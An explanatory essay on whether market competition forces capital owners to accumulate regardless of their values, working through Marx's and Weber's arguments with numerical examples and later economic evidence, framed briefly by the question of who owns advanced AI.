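# Does market competition force owners to accumulate whatever they value? Marx, Weber and the owners of AI

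## What do Marx and Weber claim about owners and competition?

Karl Marx (1818–1883) and Max Weber (1864–1920) were German thinkers who wrote about capitalism a generation apart. Both held that an economy of competing firms limits the freedom of owners as well as workers. Marx argued that competition forces every capitalist, whatever his character, to keep expanding his business or lose it. Weber argued that capitalism drew some of its early strength from a religious ethic but could later do without it, because people who did not behave as the market required went out of business. If they were right, the values of an economy's owners matter less than one might think.

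In *Capital Volume One*, Marx wrote that competition forces a capitalist to keep extending his capital merely to preserve it. Under what he called the coercive laws of competition, rivals make each capitalist cut costs and expand, whether he wants to or not. Marx explained in his preface that he treated individuals only as personifications of economic categories, and that he was the last person to hold a man responsible for social relations that had made him what he was. He therefore called the capitalist "personified capital" so far as the capitalist acts only to make capital grow. The same man may also be a father, a churchgoer or a collector of paintings, but Marx's theory leaves those sides of him out.

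Weber instead asked why anyone would come to regard making money methodically as a duty and an end in itself, an attitude he called the "spirit of capitalism". He traced it to the Protestant idea of a calling, which meant work as a task set by God and, later, work as a duty in itself. On competition, Weber (1905) argued in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* that the capitalism of his own day did not need people to accept this ethic consciously. A manufacturer who goes against the rules of the market for long enough will disappear from it, he wrote, just as a worker who cannot adapt will end up without a job. In his closing pages, he added that capitalism rested on mechanical foundations and no longer needed religious support.

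The question has returned because a few companies and individuals own the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some of those companies began with stated purposes other than profit. If such systems come to do much of the world's work, a great deal could depend on what their owners want, unless competition leaves them no choice.

Both books exist in several versions. Marx published the first German edition of *Capital*, volume I, in 1867 and revised the text for later German and French editions. After Marx's death, his collaborator Friedrich Engels used Marx's notes to prepare a third German edition in 1883, and later published the remaining volumes. The English translation of volume I follows the third edition, as Engels explains in *Editor's Prefaces*. Weber published *The Protestant Ethic* as journal essays in 1904 and 1905, then revised it in 1920, adding comments on his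 critics. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons translated the revised version in 1930 and introduced its famous phrase for the modern economic order, the "iron cage". Baehr (2001), in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"*, explains that Weber's original phrase, *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, is closer to "a shell as hard as steel".

### One firm: a cotton-spinning mill

Marx used "capital" to mean money that someone lays out in order to get more money back. In his example, a peasant who sells corn and buys clothes is finished once he has the clothes. A merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 ends with money, just as he began, so he has the same reason to lay out the £110 as he had to lay out the £100. Marx called the extra £10 surplus-value, and he thought that this kind of buying and selling has no natural stopping point.

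In Marx's example, a master-spinner with £10,000 spends £8,000 on cotton, machinery and the like, and £2,000 on wages. The people he hires do wage labour, which means they sell him their working time because they have no mill or cotton of their own. Over the year they produce 240,000 pounds of yarn, which he sells for £12,000, or one shilling (twelve pence) a pound. He gets back his £10,000 plus another £2,000, which Marx calls surplus-value.

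Marx traced the whole £2,000 to unpaid labour. He argued that the spinners add £4,000 of value to the cotton and receive half of it as wages. Most economists today reject this explanation of profit. But the claim about competition can still be true, because it requires only a surplus and an owner who decides what to do with it.

Surplus-value and profit are closely related but not the same. The capitalist who runs production receives the surplus first, but Marx pointed out that he has to share it with others with a claim on it, such as lenders and landlords. A spinner who made £2,000 in surplus-value and had borrowed half of his £10,000 capital at 5 per cent would owe £250 in interest and keep £1,750 as profit.

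The spinner can consume the £2,000. If he does so every year, the mill stays the same size, which Marx called simple reproduction. Or he can put the money back into the business, spending £1,600 on more cotton and machinery and £400 on more spinners, and this new capital brings in a further £400 a year. Turning profit back into capital is accumulation. Consumption includes more than luxury, since a spinner who gives his £2,000 to a chapel, or spends it on better cottages for his workers, has accumulated no more than one who spends it on wine.

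An owner's values matter when he divides the surplus between accumulation and everything else. Marx stressed that the owner alone makes this division, and called it "his deliberate act". But both Marx and Weber questioned how much freedom he has in making it.

A spinner's surplus depends partly on other mills. Suppose rivals selling yarn of the same quality bring the price down from twelve pence a pound to eleven. His output now sells for £11,000 instead of £12,000, which halves his surplus although nothing inside his mill has changed. At ten pence he only gets his money back, and below that he loses capital every year he carries on. According to Marx, the remedy is to produce more cheaply, usually on a larger scale, which takes capital that somebody must first have accumulated.

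### Who counts as an owner

The master-spinner provides the money, gives the orders and keeps the surplus. In larger firms, different people often fill these roles, so it is less clear whose values are relevant.

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann defines a firm's owners as the people who have the formal rights to control it and to take its profits. *the ownership of firms* (2018), a blog post on his theory, points out that a non-profit organisation therefore has no owners, since somebody controls it but nobody may take its profits. Other economists define ownership by control alone. According to *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm*, the owner of an asset is whoever may decide how it is used when contract, custom and law don't settle the question. By that standard, the people who control a non-profit's assets look much more like owners. Owners also don't have to be investors.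 Hansmann's *Ownership Of The Firm* lists firms owned by their employees, such as professional partnerships, by their suppliers, such as farm marketing cooperatives, and by their customers, such as mutual insurance companies.

Marx saw that owning a company was becoming separate from managing it. In *Capital Vol. III Part V*, he wrote that a joint-stock company turns the working capitalist into a manager of other people's money and the owner into a "mere owner" who collects dividends. He compared the manager to a conductor, who need not own the orchestra's instruments. In *Marx on the Corporation*, the economist J. W. Mason (2020) sees a difficulty here for Marx's own theory. Once firms borrow their capital or hire salaried managers, Mason finds it far from obvious whether the capitalist is the person who owns the capital or the person who manages it.

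The split between owners and managers affects whose values a company follows. A manager who would like to pay higher wages may answer to shareholders who refuse. A manager may also ignore the wishes of shareholders with strong principles, and LibreTexts' *Who Owns a Firm* notes that monitoring managers is difficult when a firm has many owners. Managers also risk their jobs, while owners risk their capital. So when a company drifts away from its founding purpose, either competition or its managers may have overridden its owners, and one has to know who held which rights to tell which.

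### Constraint, displacement and change of values

The statement that competition overrides what owners value can describe three different effects on a person. A shop can illustrate all three.

A baker closes on Sundays because she believes people should have a day of rest. A chain opens a branch across the street that trades all week. She starts losing customers, so she opens on Sundays too, though she still thinks it wrong and would close again if the chain did. This is an example of constraint, in which an owner acts against values she still holds.

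A second baker in the same position refuses to open. His takings fall until he can no longer pay the rent, and the chain buys his lease. This is displacement. He never acted against his beliefs, but they no longer affect when the shop opens.

A third baker at first regrets opening on Sundays. After some years she enjoys the crowd and the money, and has come to think closing would be lazy. She would stay open even if the chain left town. Her values have changed, and although she still owns the shop and does as she likes, she no longer wants what she wanted at first.

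Suppose that a town has ten bakeries, and that five of the owners believe in Sunday rest and close that day. Twenty years later, all ten bakeries open every day. Any of the three accounts could explain this change. If a survey finds that five owners would still rather close on Sundays, the likely explanation is constraint. If it finds that none would, constraint is ruled out, but the survey cannot show whether the five bakers changed their minds or sold to people who never cared about Sundays. To find out, one needs to know whether the bakeries have changed owners.

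Marx and Weber both offer real cases, but each supports less than it may seem to. One of the clearest examples of constraint in *Capital* concerns workers. In the late 1840s a British factory inspector, Leonard Horner, asked mill hands in Lancashire about the length of the working day, and about 70 per cent favoured ten hours. Marx reports that most of the men then working longer shifts told Horner they would much prefer ten hours at lower pay, but that others would take their places at once if they refused the longer hours. An owner who faces competitors may be in a similar position. But the men still preferred ten hours despite working longer, so testimony like theirs is good evidence of constraint and, if anything, evidence against a change of values.

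On the displacement of owners, *Capital Vol. III Part V* remarks that after every crisis the English factory districts had plenty of former manufacturers who would manage, for low wages, the factories they used to own. Engels added a footnote about a man he knew of, whose workers took over the factory as a cooperative after his bankruptcy and hired him to run it. These men had lost their positions, but not necessarily because of anything they valued, since a crisis can ruin an owner who cares only about profit. Business failures are relevant to the argument only where the owner's other aims helped to cause them.

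Owners can also be displaced gradually, without their businesses failing. Suppose two spinners each start with £10,000 and earn 20 per cent a year. One consumes his whole surplus and the other reinvests all of hers. After ten years he still has £10,000 and she has about £61,900, so his share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about 14 per cent. This matters little if he wanted a comfortable life, but if he wanted a say in how the trade treats its workers, most of that influence has passed to someone else.

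Change of values is the hardest of the three to establish. Weber described businessmen who, if asked why they never rested, might say that they were providing for their grandchildren, but whose truer answer was that business had become a necessary part of their lives. Such a man is not constrained, because he is doing what he wants. He may have wanted something else at first and acquired this attitude over years of trading, or he may always have had it and outlasted competitors who did not. Weber wrote that capitalism "educates and selects" the people it needs, which covers both possibilities, but only the education is a change of values. A description of successful owners at one moment cannot show which occurred. We would also need a record of what the same people wanted before they faced competition.

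## How does competition force a capitalist to accumulate, according to Marx?

Marx's account is mainly about how competitors' prices limit what a capitalist can do, whatever he wants. The economist Giulio Palermo (2017), in *Competition*, points out that Marx never wrote the full treatment of competition he had planned, so readers have to assemble his argument from several works. It begins with a simple calculation about a workshop.

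### One producer doubles his output

In *Das Kapital*, volume I, chapter 12, Marx imagines a worker who makes 12 articles in a twelve-hour day. Each article sells for a shilling, or twelve pence, and uses up sixpence worth of materials and equipment, so a day's output sells for 12 shillings and uses up 6 shillings' worth of materials and equipment. The employer pays the worker 5 shillings and keeps the remaining shilling.

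One employer then finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day. The cost of his materials doubles to 12 shillings but the wage stays at 5, so each article costs him 8½ pence instead of 11. Marx reasoned that he would have to lower his price to sell twice as many. At 10 pence each, he takes in 20 shillings a day and keeps 3.

The other employers now lose their customers if they keep charging a shilling. If they match the new price but keep the old method, each takes in 10 shillings a day and spends 11. Marx did not work out this loss, but it follows from his figures. The rivals have to adopt the new method, and as they do so the price falls further. According to Marx's theory of value, it settles at ninepence, and each employer again makes a profit of a shilling a day.

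| | Articles a day | Price | Takings | Materials | Wages | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All producers, old method | 12 | 12 pence | 12s | 6s | 5s | 1s |
| First producer with the new method | 24 | 10 pence | 20s | 12s | 5s | 3s |
| Rival with the old method at the new price | 12 | 10 pence | 10s | 6s | 5s | loss of 1s |
| All producers, new method | 24 | 9 pence | 18s | 12s | 5s | 1s |

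The final price of ninepence depends on Marx's view that only labour adds value, but the pressure on the rivals does not. Whatever the source of profit, a producer using the old method loses money at any price below elevenpence. The employers' motives also matter little. The first must want the extra 2 shillings, though perhaps to fund a chapel, and the others need only want to stay in business.

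Competition pushes a capitalist to spend less money, which is not always the same as using less labour. In *Capital Vol. III*, Marx imagined an article that costs 20 shillings to make, including 2 shillings in wages. A new machine halves the labour, saving a shilling in wages, but adds a shilling in wear and tear. The article still costs 20 shillings, so the employer has no reason to buy the machine, especially if it would turn his present equipment into scrap. An owner who bought it anyway, to spare his workers labour, would have to bear the loss of the old equipment himself.

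### Why keeping a business means enlarging it

So far, competition forces the rivals to change their method, but it doesn't force anyone to save. The first employer can spend his extra 2 shillings on himself, and the rivals could change their method once and then go back to consuming all their profit. Marx needed a further premise to show that competition forces employers to accumulate as well as cut costs.

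Marx supplied it in chapter 24 of the same volume, where he wrote that a given business needs more and more capital as capitalist production develops, so its owner has to extend his capital merely to preserve it. The figures from chapter 12 give a small example. A producer laid out 11 shillings a day on materials and wages with the old method and lays out 17 with the new one. Somebody has to put up the extra 6 shillings before he sells anything, and once everyone has adopted the new method, he makes only the same shilling of surplus as before.

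Machinery makes the increase much larger. Marx estimated that half of the capital in spinning was spent on wages at the beginning of the eighteenth century, but only one-eighth by his own day, with the rest going on materials and equipment. A master with a wage bill of £2,000 would therefore have needed £4,000 of capital in the earlier period and £16,000 in Marx's day.

In chapter 25, Marx explained why owners cannot stay small. Firms compete by selling cheaply. How cheaply they can sell depends on the productivity of labour, which depends on the scale of production, so larger capitals beat smaller ones. The owners of small capitals crowd into trades that modern industry has only partly taken over, where many of them compete and ruin one another. *Capital Vol. III* adds that small capitals can compete while an invention is new, but are shut out once the expensive equipment becomes standard.

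A capitalist who doesn't improve or expand production can also lose capital. Suppose a spinner pays £5,000 for machines, and better ones then reduce their value to £2,000. He is £3,000 poorer, even though his machines are still in good order and he has consumed only his profit. Marx had both this kind of depreciation and the struggle over prices in mind when he wrote in *Capital Vol. III* that capitalists must improve and expand production "merely as a means of self-preservation and under penalty of ruin".

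That passage comes from his discussion of a supposed tendency for the rate of profit to fall, which even Marxists still dispute, as Palermo notes. The argument about scale doesn't depend on that tendency. Even if a spinner's capital goes on earning 20 per cent a year, he will have to expand if the smallest mill that can compete keeps getting bigger.

### How much of his profit must an owner reinvest?

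Marx's premises support the conclusion that competition forces a capitalist to reinvest enough to keep up, which is not necessarily as much as he can. Marx seems to say something stronger in chapter 24, where he wrote, "Accumulate, accumulate! That is Moses and the prophets!" Suppose that the smallest mill able to sell at the going price needs £10,000 of capital, that this minimum grows by 5 per cent a year, and that a spinner with exactly £10,000 makes £2,000 a year. To keep up, he must add £500 in the first year, a quarter of his profit, and he can do what he likes with the other £1,500.

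More generally, if the minimum capital grows at a rate *g* and capital earns profit at a rate *r*, an owner who starts at the minimum has to reinvest a share *g*/*r* of his profit to stay there. If rivals bring down the price of yarn and halve his profit to £1,000, the share rises from a quarter to a half. If his profit falls to £500, he must reinvest all of it. If it falls further, he cannot keep up out of his own profits, however frugally he lives. Competition can also raise the amount he has to reinvest while reducing the profit he takes it from.

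How fast the minimum grows depends largely on the advantages of size. If a bigger mill always spins more cheaply than a smaller one, an owner has to keep pace with his most determined rival, even if that means reinvesting everything. If costs stop falling once a mill has, say, £20,000 of capital, an owner who has reached that size can let others grow past him and stay in business with a smaller share of the trade.

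Marx tended to assume that the advantages of size continue. He did mention opposing forces: families divide their property among heirs, new capitals split off from old ones, and production by older methods continues alongside the new. In *Capital Vol. III* he wrote that the concentration of capital would soon cause capitalist production to collapse if nothing counteracted it. These exceptions matter a good deal to an owner with aims other than accumulation. He may be able to spend most of his profit as he pleases in a trade with settled technology and good margins, but if the necessary investment doubles every two years, he would need to increase his capital by about 41 per cent a year, which few owners could do from profit alone.

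### Borrowed money and sold shares

Marx claimed in chapter 24 that a capitalist can extend his capital only "by means of progressive accumulation", but his next chapter describes other ways to extend it. Credit, he wrote, gathers money scattered across society and makes it available to individual capitalists or groups of them. Joint-stock companies pool the capital of many investors. According to Marx, the world would still have no railways if it had needed to wait for a few individuals to accumulate enough to build one.

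He called this process centralisation. It regroups existing capital, whereas accumulation creates new capital out of profit. Some of the money comes from people whom competition has shut out. In *Capital Vol. III*, Marx described how capitals too small to work on their own are lent to the managers of large enterprises.

A firm can therefore grow even if its owner saves nothing, so he can be forced to expand without being forced to accumulate. Suppose a spinner has £10,000 invested in his mill, earns 20 per cent a year and has to double the mill's size. Reinvesting all his profit would take nearly four years, but he can expand immediately if he borrows £10,000 at 5 per cent. The larger mill earns £4,000 a year. After paying £500 in interest, he can consume £3,500 a year, compared with the £2,000 he earned before.

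Without debts, the spinner's mill could survive a year with no profit, but now he must pay £500 on his loan even when trade is bad. If he can't, the lender may take the mill. The lender may also attach conditions to the loan. If the spinner wants to pay more than the usual wage, he has to do it out of what remains after the interest, and persuade the lender that he can afford it.

Selling shares avoids the fixed payment but divides control. Suppose the spinner raises the £10,000 he needs by selling new shares on the same terms as his own. He now owns half of a £20,000 company. If the company has to double again and he still saves nothing, he owns a quarter, and after a third doubling, an eighth. His original £10,000 is intact, and as long as the company earns 20 per cent and pays it all out, he receives £2,000 a year, as he did at the start. But other people hold seven-eighths of the votes,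 and they may see no reason to build cottages for the workers. He could try to sell shares with fewer votes, if buyers will accept them, or look for shareholders who want what he wants.

Outside finance thus replaces constraint with a form of displacement. An owner who reinvests his profit is constrained because he gives up the other things he wanted to do with it. If he sells shares instead, he can go on spending his income as he likes, but he gradually loses the power to decide how the firm behaves, and this can happen even if he never has a bad year. The capital that lenders and new shareholders provide usually comes from somebody's saving, so Marx's claim may hold for capitalists as a group even where a particular owner consumes everything he earns.

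### Personified capital and the miser

Economists of Marx's time often explained profit as a reward for self-denial. One of them, Nassau Senior, proposed replacing the word "capital" with "abstinence". Marx thought this absurd, and his idea of the capitalist as personified capital is partly an answer to it. He accepted that the capitalist shares the miser's passion for wealth as such. But he attributed the miser's passion to a personal peculiarity, and the capitalist's to the social mechanism in which the capitalist is one of the wheels.

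A miser who starts to enjoy his money loses only what he spends, but a capitalist who does the same while his rivals go on expanding may lose his business as well. In Marx's view, the capitalist's wealth grows with the labour he gets out of other people, not with his thrift, though thrift determines how much of that wealth becomes new capital. Marx wrote that, so far as the capitalist acts purely for his capital, his private consumption is "a robbery perpetrated on accumulation". He compared this to double-entry bookkeeping, in which the clerk enters the owner's personal spending as a charge against his capital.

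Marx acknowledged that real capitalists did not live like this for long. Once they are well established, he wrote, they stop being mere incarnations of capital and learn to smile at the old enthusiasm for self-denial. Such a man wants both to accumulate and to enjoy himself, which Marx described with a line from Goethe's *Faust* about two souls in one breast. Some luxury even helps business, because a rich man's house and carriage suggest that he is safe to lend to. A certain amount of display therefore becomes a cost of running a firm.

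Marx took his example from Dr Aikin's 1795 description of Manchester. The town's first manufacturers worked hard for a bare living. Their successors had made small fortunes but worked just as hard and lived as plainly. In the early eighteenth century, a manufacturer who served his guests a pint of foreign wine risked his neighbours' disapproval, and nobody actually engaged in business kept a carriage until 1758. In the last thirty years of the century, manufacturers lived in much greater luxury, paid for by trade with every part of Europe.

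This history fits the calculation about *g* and *r* better than it fits the slogan about Moses and the prophets. Marx wrote that profits in the early period were so low that a manufacturer had to be extremely frugal to accumulate anything. Later, when profits had grown, he could reinvest and live well too. Marx conceded that the capitalist's spending grows with his accumulation "without the one necessarily restricting the other". An owner who could afford the wine and the carriage could have paid for a school instead, and competition would have forced neither choice. The neighbours' disapproval also put pressure on a manufacturer's spending, independently of the cotton market.

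### Does competition create the drive to accumulate?

Marx seems to deny that rivals are an owner's only reason to accumulate. If they were, an owner without rivals could stop. In Notebook IV of the *Grundrisse*, a set of notebooks from 1857–58 that he never published, he called competition "nothing other than the inner nature of capital", which appears as the action of many capitals on one another. Near the end of Notebook VI, he repeated that competition only turns what already lies in capital's nature into an outside necessity. He added that free competition frees capital, not individuals.

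The cotton merchant with his £110 has no natural point at which to stop accumulating, even if nobody competes with him. Marx therefore thought it was a mistake to begin an explanation of accumulation with competition. In chapter 12 of *Das Kapital*, he compared competition to the apparent motions of the planets, which make sense only to people who know the real motions.

Palermo defends a version of this view. He describes competition as the enforcer of capital's laws. In his account, it divides total profit among firms but cannot explain why there is any profit, which Marx attributes to unpaid labour. Yet Palermo also calls capital and competition two sides of the same coin, and holds that competition forces each capitalist to accumulate his own part of the total. These claims are compatible, because competition may explain a great deal about what capitalists do with their profit even if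 it explains nothing about where that profit comes from.

Specialists disagree about how far Marx separated his analysis of capital from his analysis of competition. He originally planned to describe "capital in general" first and competition afterwards. Palermo reports that Roman Rosdolsky thought Marx had abandoned this plan because he could not leave out the relations between capitals. Fred Moseley thinks Marx kept the distinction and dropped only the term "capital in general".

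The philosopher Søren Mau (2019), in *Mute Compulsion*, gives the market a more independent role. He treats the relation between owners and workers and the relation among producers who sell to a market as connected but distinct sources of capital's power. He therefore disagrees with John Weeks, who derived competition from the relation between owners and workers. Mau also rejects Moishe Postone's suggestion that an administration might take over the market's role in making producers raise their productivity. Mau replies that state coercion would then have replaced economic pressure, and he doubts that the result should still be called capitalism.

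To argue that exploitation does not by itself create a market, Mau imagines a society in which workers own nothing and have to work for one of several large employers. The employers compete for workers by offering better housing or shorter hours, but they produce for themselves and their workers and sell nothing. Such an employer could consume his whole surplus every year instead of accumulating, since he has no customers for a rival to win by underselling him. He might still have to treat his workers well enough to keep them.

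A remark in *Capital Vol. III* supports the same reading. Marx wrote that if the formation of capital were left to a few large, established firms, "the vital flame of production would be altogether extinguished". Their large total profits would make up for a low rate of profit. He evidently expected owners without challengers to slacken, which is hard to explain if the drive to expand lies in capital itself. He also expected competition to reduce the number of competitors. In *Das Kapital* he described the limit of this process as a single company owning all of a society's capital. In the *Grundrisse*, however, he had called a universal capital with no others facing it a "non-thing".

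Both readings are partly right. If ten spinners in the same market want only a steady living, none of them cuts prices to win the others' customers, so none is under pressure to expand, even though all ten are capitalists. If one of them, or a newcomer, begins to want more, the others have to respond. Competition makes them act as though they shared his ambition, though it didn't create that ambition. An owner's freedom therefore depends less on what most of his competitors want than on what the most aggressive of them wants and can afford to do.

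### Do firms invest more when they face more competition?

Economists have tested one part of this argument. If competition makes firms expand, firms that face less of it should invest less. In *Declining Competition and Investment in the U.S.*, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2017) argued that weakening competition was part of the reason American companies had invested less since the early 2000s than their Tobin's Q would predict. Tobin's Q compares a firm's market value with the cost of replacing its assets, and a high Q normally suggests that new investment would be profitable.

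A simple comparison of industries could not show whether competition raises investment, because a promising industry attracts both new firms and new investment. Gutiérrez and Philippon therefore looked for changes in competition that were not caused by an industry's prospects. In manufacturing, they studied competition from China and found that the leading American firms responded by investing and innovating more. Outside manufacturing, they studied the late 1990s, when unusually many firms entered some industries for reasons unrelated to demand in the following decade. Industries with more of this excess entry later invested more at a given level of Q.

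In a November 2017 version of the paper, Gutiérrez and Philippon added a test based on large mergers, which suddenly make an industry more concentrated. They concluded that competition increases investment. The effect was strongest among industry leaders and for intangible assets, which include software and the results of research.

According to an estimate reported in *The Economist* and reproduced in research by Thomas Philippon and Germán Gutiérrez (2017), the United States would have had 4 per cent more capital if leading firms had kept up their share of total investment after 2000. That is roughly what non-financial companies invest in two years. The shortfall is substantial, but it also means that firms kept investing a great deal even when competition weakened.

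*From Good to Bad Concentration?* (Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon, 2019) found that large firms do not always mean weak competition. In the 1990s, American industries became more concentrated while price competition grew tougher and the leading firms became more productive. This is close to what Marx described in chapter 25, where large capitals beat small ones by selling more cheaply. After 2000, the evidence pointed to declining competition and higher barriers to entry, and greater concentration was associated with lower investment.

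These findings support Marx more on how firms behave than on how owners do. A firm that responds to Chinese competition by building a new plant may pay for it with borrowed money. A firm that faces little competition may invest less and pay out more to its shareholders, who may accumulate just as much by investing the money in other companies. The studies also don't measure whether the owners of companies that invested more under pressure were eager or reluctant to do so.

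Competition can also become too strong to encourage investment. In *Competition and Innovation*, Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2005) compared the patents of British firms between 1973 and 1994 with the profit margins in their industries, using low margins as a sign of strong competition. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They attributed the rise to firms that are level with their rivals and innovate to get ahead, and the fall to firms that are already behind and have little to gain by catching up when competition is intense. Marx's example suggests a further difficulty for these lagging firms. The producer who keeps the old method and matches the new price loses a shilling a day, so he has no profit with which to buy the new method.

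## How did capitalism outlive the religious ethic behind it, according to Weber?

Ten spinners who want only a steady living put no pressure on one another until someone in the trade begins to want more. Weber tried to explain where people who wanted more came from. He considered greed as old as history and just as strong in places where capitalism had hardly developed, so he didn't think it was the answer. He wrote that a Neapolitan cab-driver was greedier and less scrupulous than an Englishman in similar circumstances.

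Weber looked for people who felt obliged to make money. When an associate urged the German merchant Jacob Fugger to retire and give others a chance, Fugger answered that he wanted to make money as long as he could. Weber saw only daring and personal taste in this reply. He thought Benjamin Franklin, an American printer and statesman writing more than two centuries later, presented much the same conduct as a duty.

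### Earning enough to live as before

Weber believed that people naturally want to live as they are used to living and to earn enough for that, rather than to earn more and more. He called this attitude traditionalism and illustrated it with a farm hand who mowed 2½ acres a day at 1 mark an acre. To get the harvest in faster, his employer raised the rate to 1¼ marks. The man could easily have mowed 3 acres a day and earned 3¾ marks, but he mowed only 2, which earned him his usual 2½ marks.

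Employers had often tried the opposite, cutting the rate so that people had to work harder to earn the same money. Weber thought this worked only up to a point, because badly paid workers do poorly at anything that needs skill, close attention or expensive machinery. Wages alone, high or low, could not make people work as though work were an end in itself.

Owners could be traditionalists too. A merchant might invest capital, keep proper books and sell at a profit, yet want only his usual income from his usual customers. According to Weber, this way of doing business had been the norm even in modern times, though more ambitious competitors kept disrupting it.

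He also doubted that economic conditions could explain the change. In fourteenth- and fifteenth-century Florence, the centre of European finance, the Church at best tolerated the pursuit of profit for its own sake. Rich people often left large sums to religious institutions when they died, and some repaid interest to former debtors. In Franklin's Pennsylvania, money was so scarce that trade was in danger of falling back into barter, yet people there regarded pursuing profit for its own sake as good conduct.

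### The calling and the duty to save

Weber traced the ethic to Protestant teaching about work. Martin Luther, who began the Reformation in 1517, used the word "calling" for a person's ordinary occupation, and taught people to accept the place God had given them. The Calvinists, who followed the reformer John Calvin, believed that God had already chosen whom to save and that nobody could change his decision. But they came to treat methodical, successful work as evidence that God had chosen them.

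Weber's main source was Richard Baxter, a seventeenth-century English minister whose *Christian Directory* gave Puritans practical advice on how to live. Baxter considered wasting time the worst of sins, including sleeping longer than health required. The rich had to work too, even if they did not need the money. A believer could change his calling for a more useful one, and in practice profit was the chief sign of usefulness. If God showed him a lawful way to earn more and he refused it, he was refusing to act as God's steward. Baxter wrote that he might "labour to be rich for God", but not for his own pleasure.

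Baxter also thought wealth dangerous, chiefly because it tempts people to rest and enjoy themselves. Weber argued that the teachings to work hard and to live plainly together led Puritans to build up capital, which neither would have done alone. Someone who works hard may spend all he earns, and someone who lives plainly may earn little. Weber called the result of combining them an "ascetic compulsion to save".

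Suppose the master-spinner, who had to reinvest only £500 of his £2,000 profit to keep up, is a Puritan. He spends a tenth of his profit on a comfortable house and puts the rest back into the mill, so his capital of £10,000 doubles in a little over four years. If larger mills spin more cheaply, his religion has raised the amount that his less devout rivals must reinvest to keep up with him.

Puritans were also less inclined to take their money out of business. Successful merchants in many countries bought land and began to live like nobles, but Puritans disliked that way of life. Weber cited seventeenth-century English writers who thought the Dutch had more capital because newly rich families there did not regularly buy estates. He admitted he could not show statistically how much Puritan restraint had added to the supply of capital. He also thought saving mattered less than the habit of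 organising life and business methodically.

The same teaching gave employers a different kind of worker. Weber reported that German employers often complained of young women who would not give up the methods they had learned, even when a new method would earn them more. Women raised in Pietism, a strict branch of German Protestantism, were generally the exception. They concentrated better, felt an obligation to their work and calculated what they could earn.

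### Franklin and the loss of the religious basis

Baxter might have approved of Franklin's advice, but Franklin gave it for different reasons. Franklin wrote that a man who can earn ten shillings a day and idles for half the day has thrown away five shillings, besides whatever he spent on his amusement. He also wrote that a creditor who hears a debtor's hammer at five in the morning will wait another six months for his money, but one who sees the debtor at billiards will ask for it the next day.

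Weber thought this was more than ordinary prudence, though he acknowledged that on Franklin's reasoning appearing honest would often be as useful as being honest. Franklin treated idleness as a failure of duty, not just a mistake, and he recommended earning more and more while avoiding most of the pleasures that money can buy. He was a deist, who believed in God but not in his father's strict Calvinism. Yet to explain his outlook in his autobiography, he quoted a biblical proverb his father had repeated to him as a boy, which promises that a man diligent in his business will stand before kings. Weber concluded that Franklin had kept the Puritan ethic after its religious basis had died away.

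Weber found a general explanation for the fading of the religious ethic in the writings of John Wesley, the founder of Methodism. Wesley feared that religion would always undermine itself, because it makes people hard-working and frugal, which makes them rich, and riches make them proud and worldly. "I fear, wherever riches have increased, the essence of religion has decreased," he wrote. Weber saw the same pattern in medieval monasteries, where discipline repeatedly made the monks rich and their wealth then threatened that discipline. He thought the great religious movements had their full economic effect only after religious enthusiasm had peaked, when people kept their habits of work and thrift but thought less about heaven.

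As a remedy, Wesley urged Methodists who gained and saved all they could to give away all they could as well. A mill owner who followed this advice would work hard and live plainly, but his mill would stay the same size. Weber's account suggests that most people who prospered kept gaining and saving but neglected to give. Wesley thought success was enough to change their values, without any pressure from competitors.

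### How one young man changed the linen trade

Weber introduces competition with a story about the textile trade, set in the middle of the nineteenth century. Its subject is the "putter-out", a merchant who dealt in cloth that peasants wove at home. The peasants brought their linen, often made from flax they had grown themselves, to the town where he lived. After a careful, often official, quality check, he paid them the customary price. Middlemen who supplied distant markets also came to him, and bought traditional grades of cloth from his warehouse or ordered in advance. He rarely visited customers, since letters were usually enough.

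The merchant worked perhaps five or six hours a day, and longer in the busy season. He earned enough to live respectably and save a little in good years. He got on fairly well with his competitors, who largely agreed with him about how to do business, and he spent a good part of each day at the tavern with friends. Weber stressed that this was already capitalism, because the merchant invested capital for profit and kept rational accounts. But the merchant wanted only the traditional income for the traditional amount of work.

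Then a young man from one of the merchant families went out into the country. He chose his weavers carefully and supervised them much more strictly, which turned them from peasants into labourers. He sold as directly as he could to final buyers, visited them every year and adapted the cloth to what they wanted. He also charged low prices and relied on a large turnover. He often needed no factory or power loom, and in several cases known to Weber he started with a few thousand marks borrowed from relatives.

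Suppose an established merchant sells 1,000 pieces of linen a year at a profit of 3 marks each and lives on the 3,000 marks. The young man accepts a profit of 2 marks a piece and sells 3,000 pieces, which brings him 6,000 marks. If the established merchant matches the new price and keeps all his customers, his income falls to 2,000 marks. He can spend a third less on his household, or give up his afternoons at the tavern to look for more customers.

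According to Weber, merchants who would not follow the young man had to go out of business. Some joined in and rose to the top because they preferred earning to consuming. Others tried to keep to the old ways and had to cut their spending. The successful firms reinvested their profits instead of lending them out at interest. Everyone still in the trade now lived more frugally, as Baxter would have wished, without needing to have read him.

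Constraint, displacement and a change of values may all be present here, but Weber didn't say how many merchants each affected. He introduced the old trade as a routine that "we may imagine" and named no town or firm. He explained how one ambitious competitor could end a comfortable arrangement, but not how often this happened or how many merchants kept their short hours and survived.

The first employer in Marx's workshop owed his advantage to a new method, whereas Weber's young linen merchant often has the same looms as everyone else and owes his to his attitude to work. Weber used this example to argue that the spread of modern capitalism depended more on the origin of this attitude, the spirit of capitalism, than on the source of the money. He thought that people with this spirit would find the capital they needed, but that they could not acquire the spirit just by having capital.

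### Why selection cannot explain the beginning

Once the young man has appeared, competition can explain much of what follows. Weber called this process an economic survival of the fittest, but he pointed out that competition can spread a way of life only if somebody already lives that way. He added that whole groups must have shared it, not just isolated individuals.

The linen story need not contradict Weber, even though one young man transforms the trade, because many other people already did business his way at the time. Even so, Weber wrote, the first innovator regularly met with mistrust and moral indignation, and sometimes hatred. His neighbours often invented stories about his past. He needed an unusually strong character to carry on, and his customers and workers had to trust him. A merchant who behaved like this in medieval Florence would also have had the Church against him. A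 congregation that admired hard work and plain living would have made such a man's position much easier, which is one reason to think that groups mattered.

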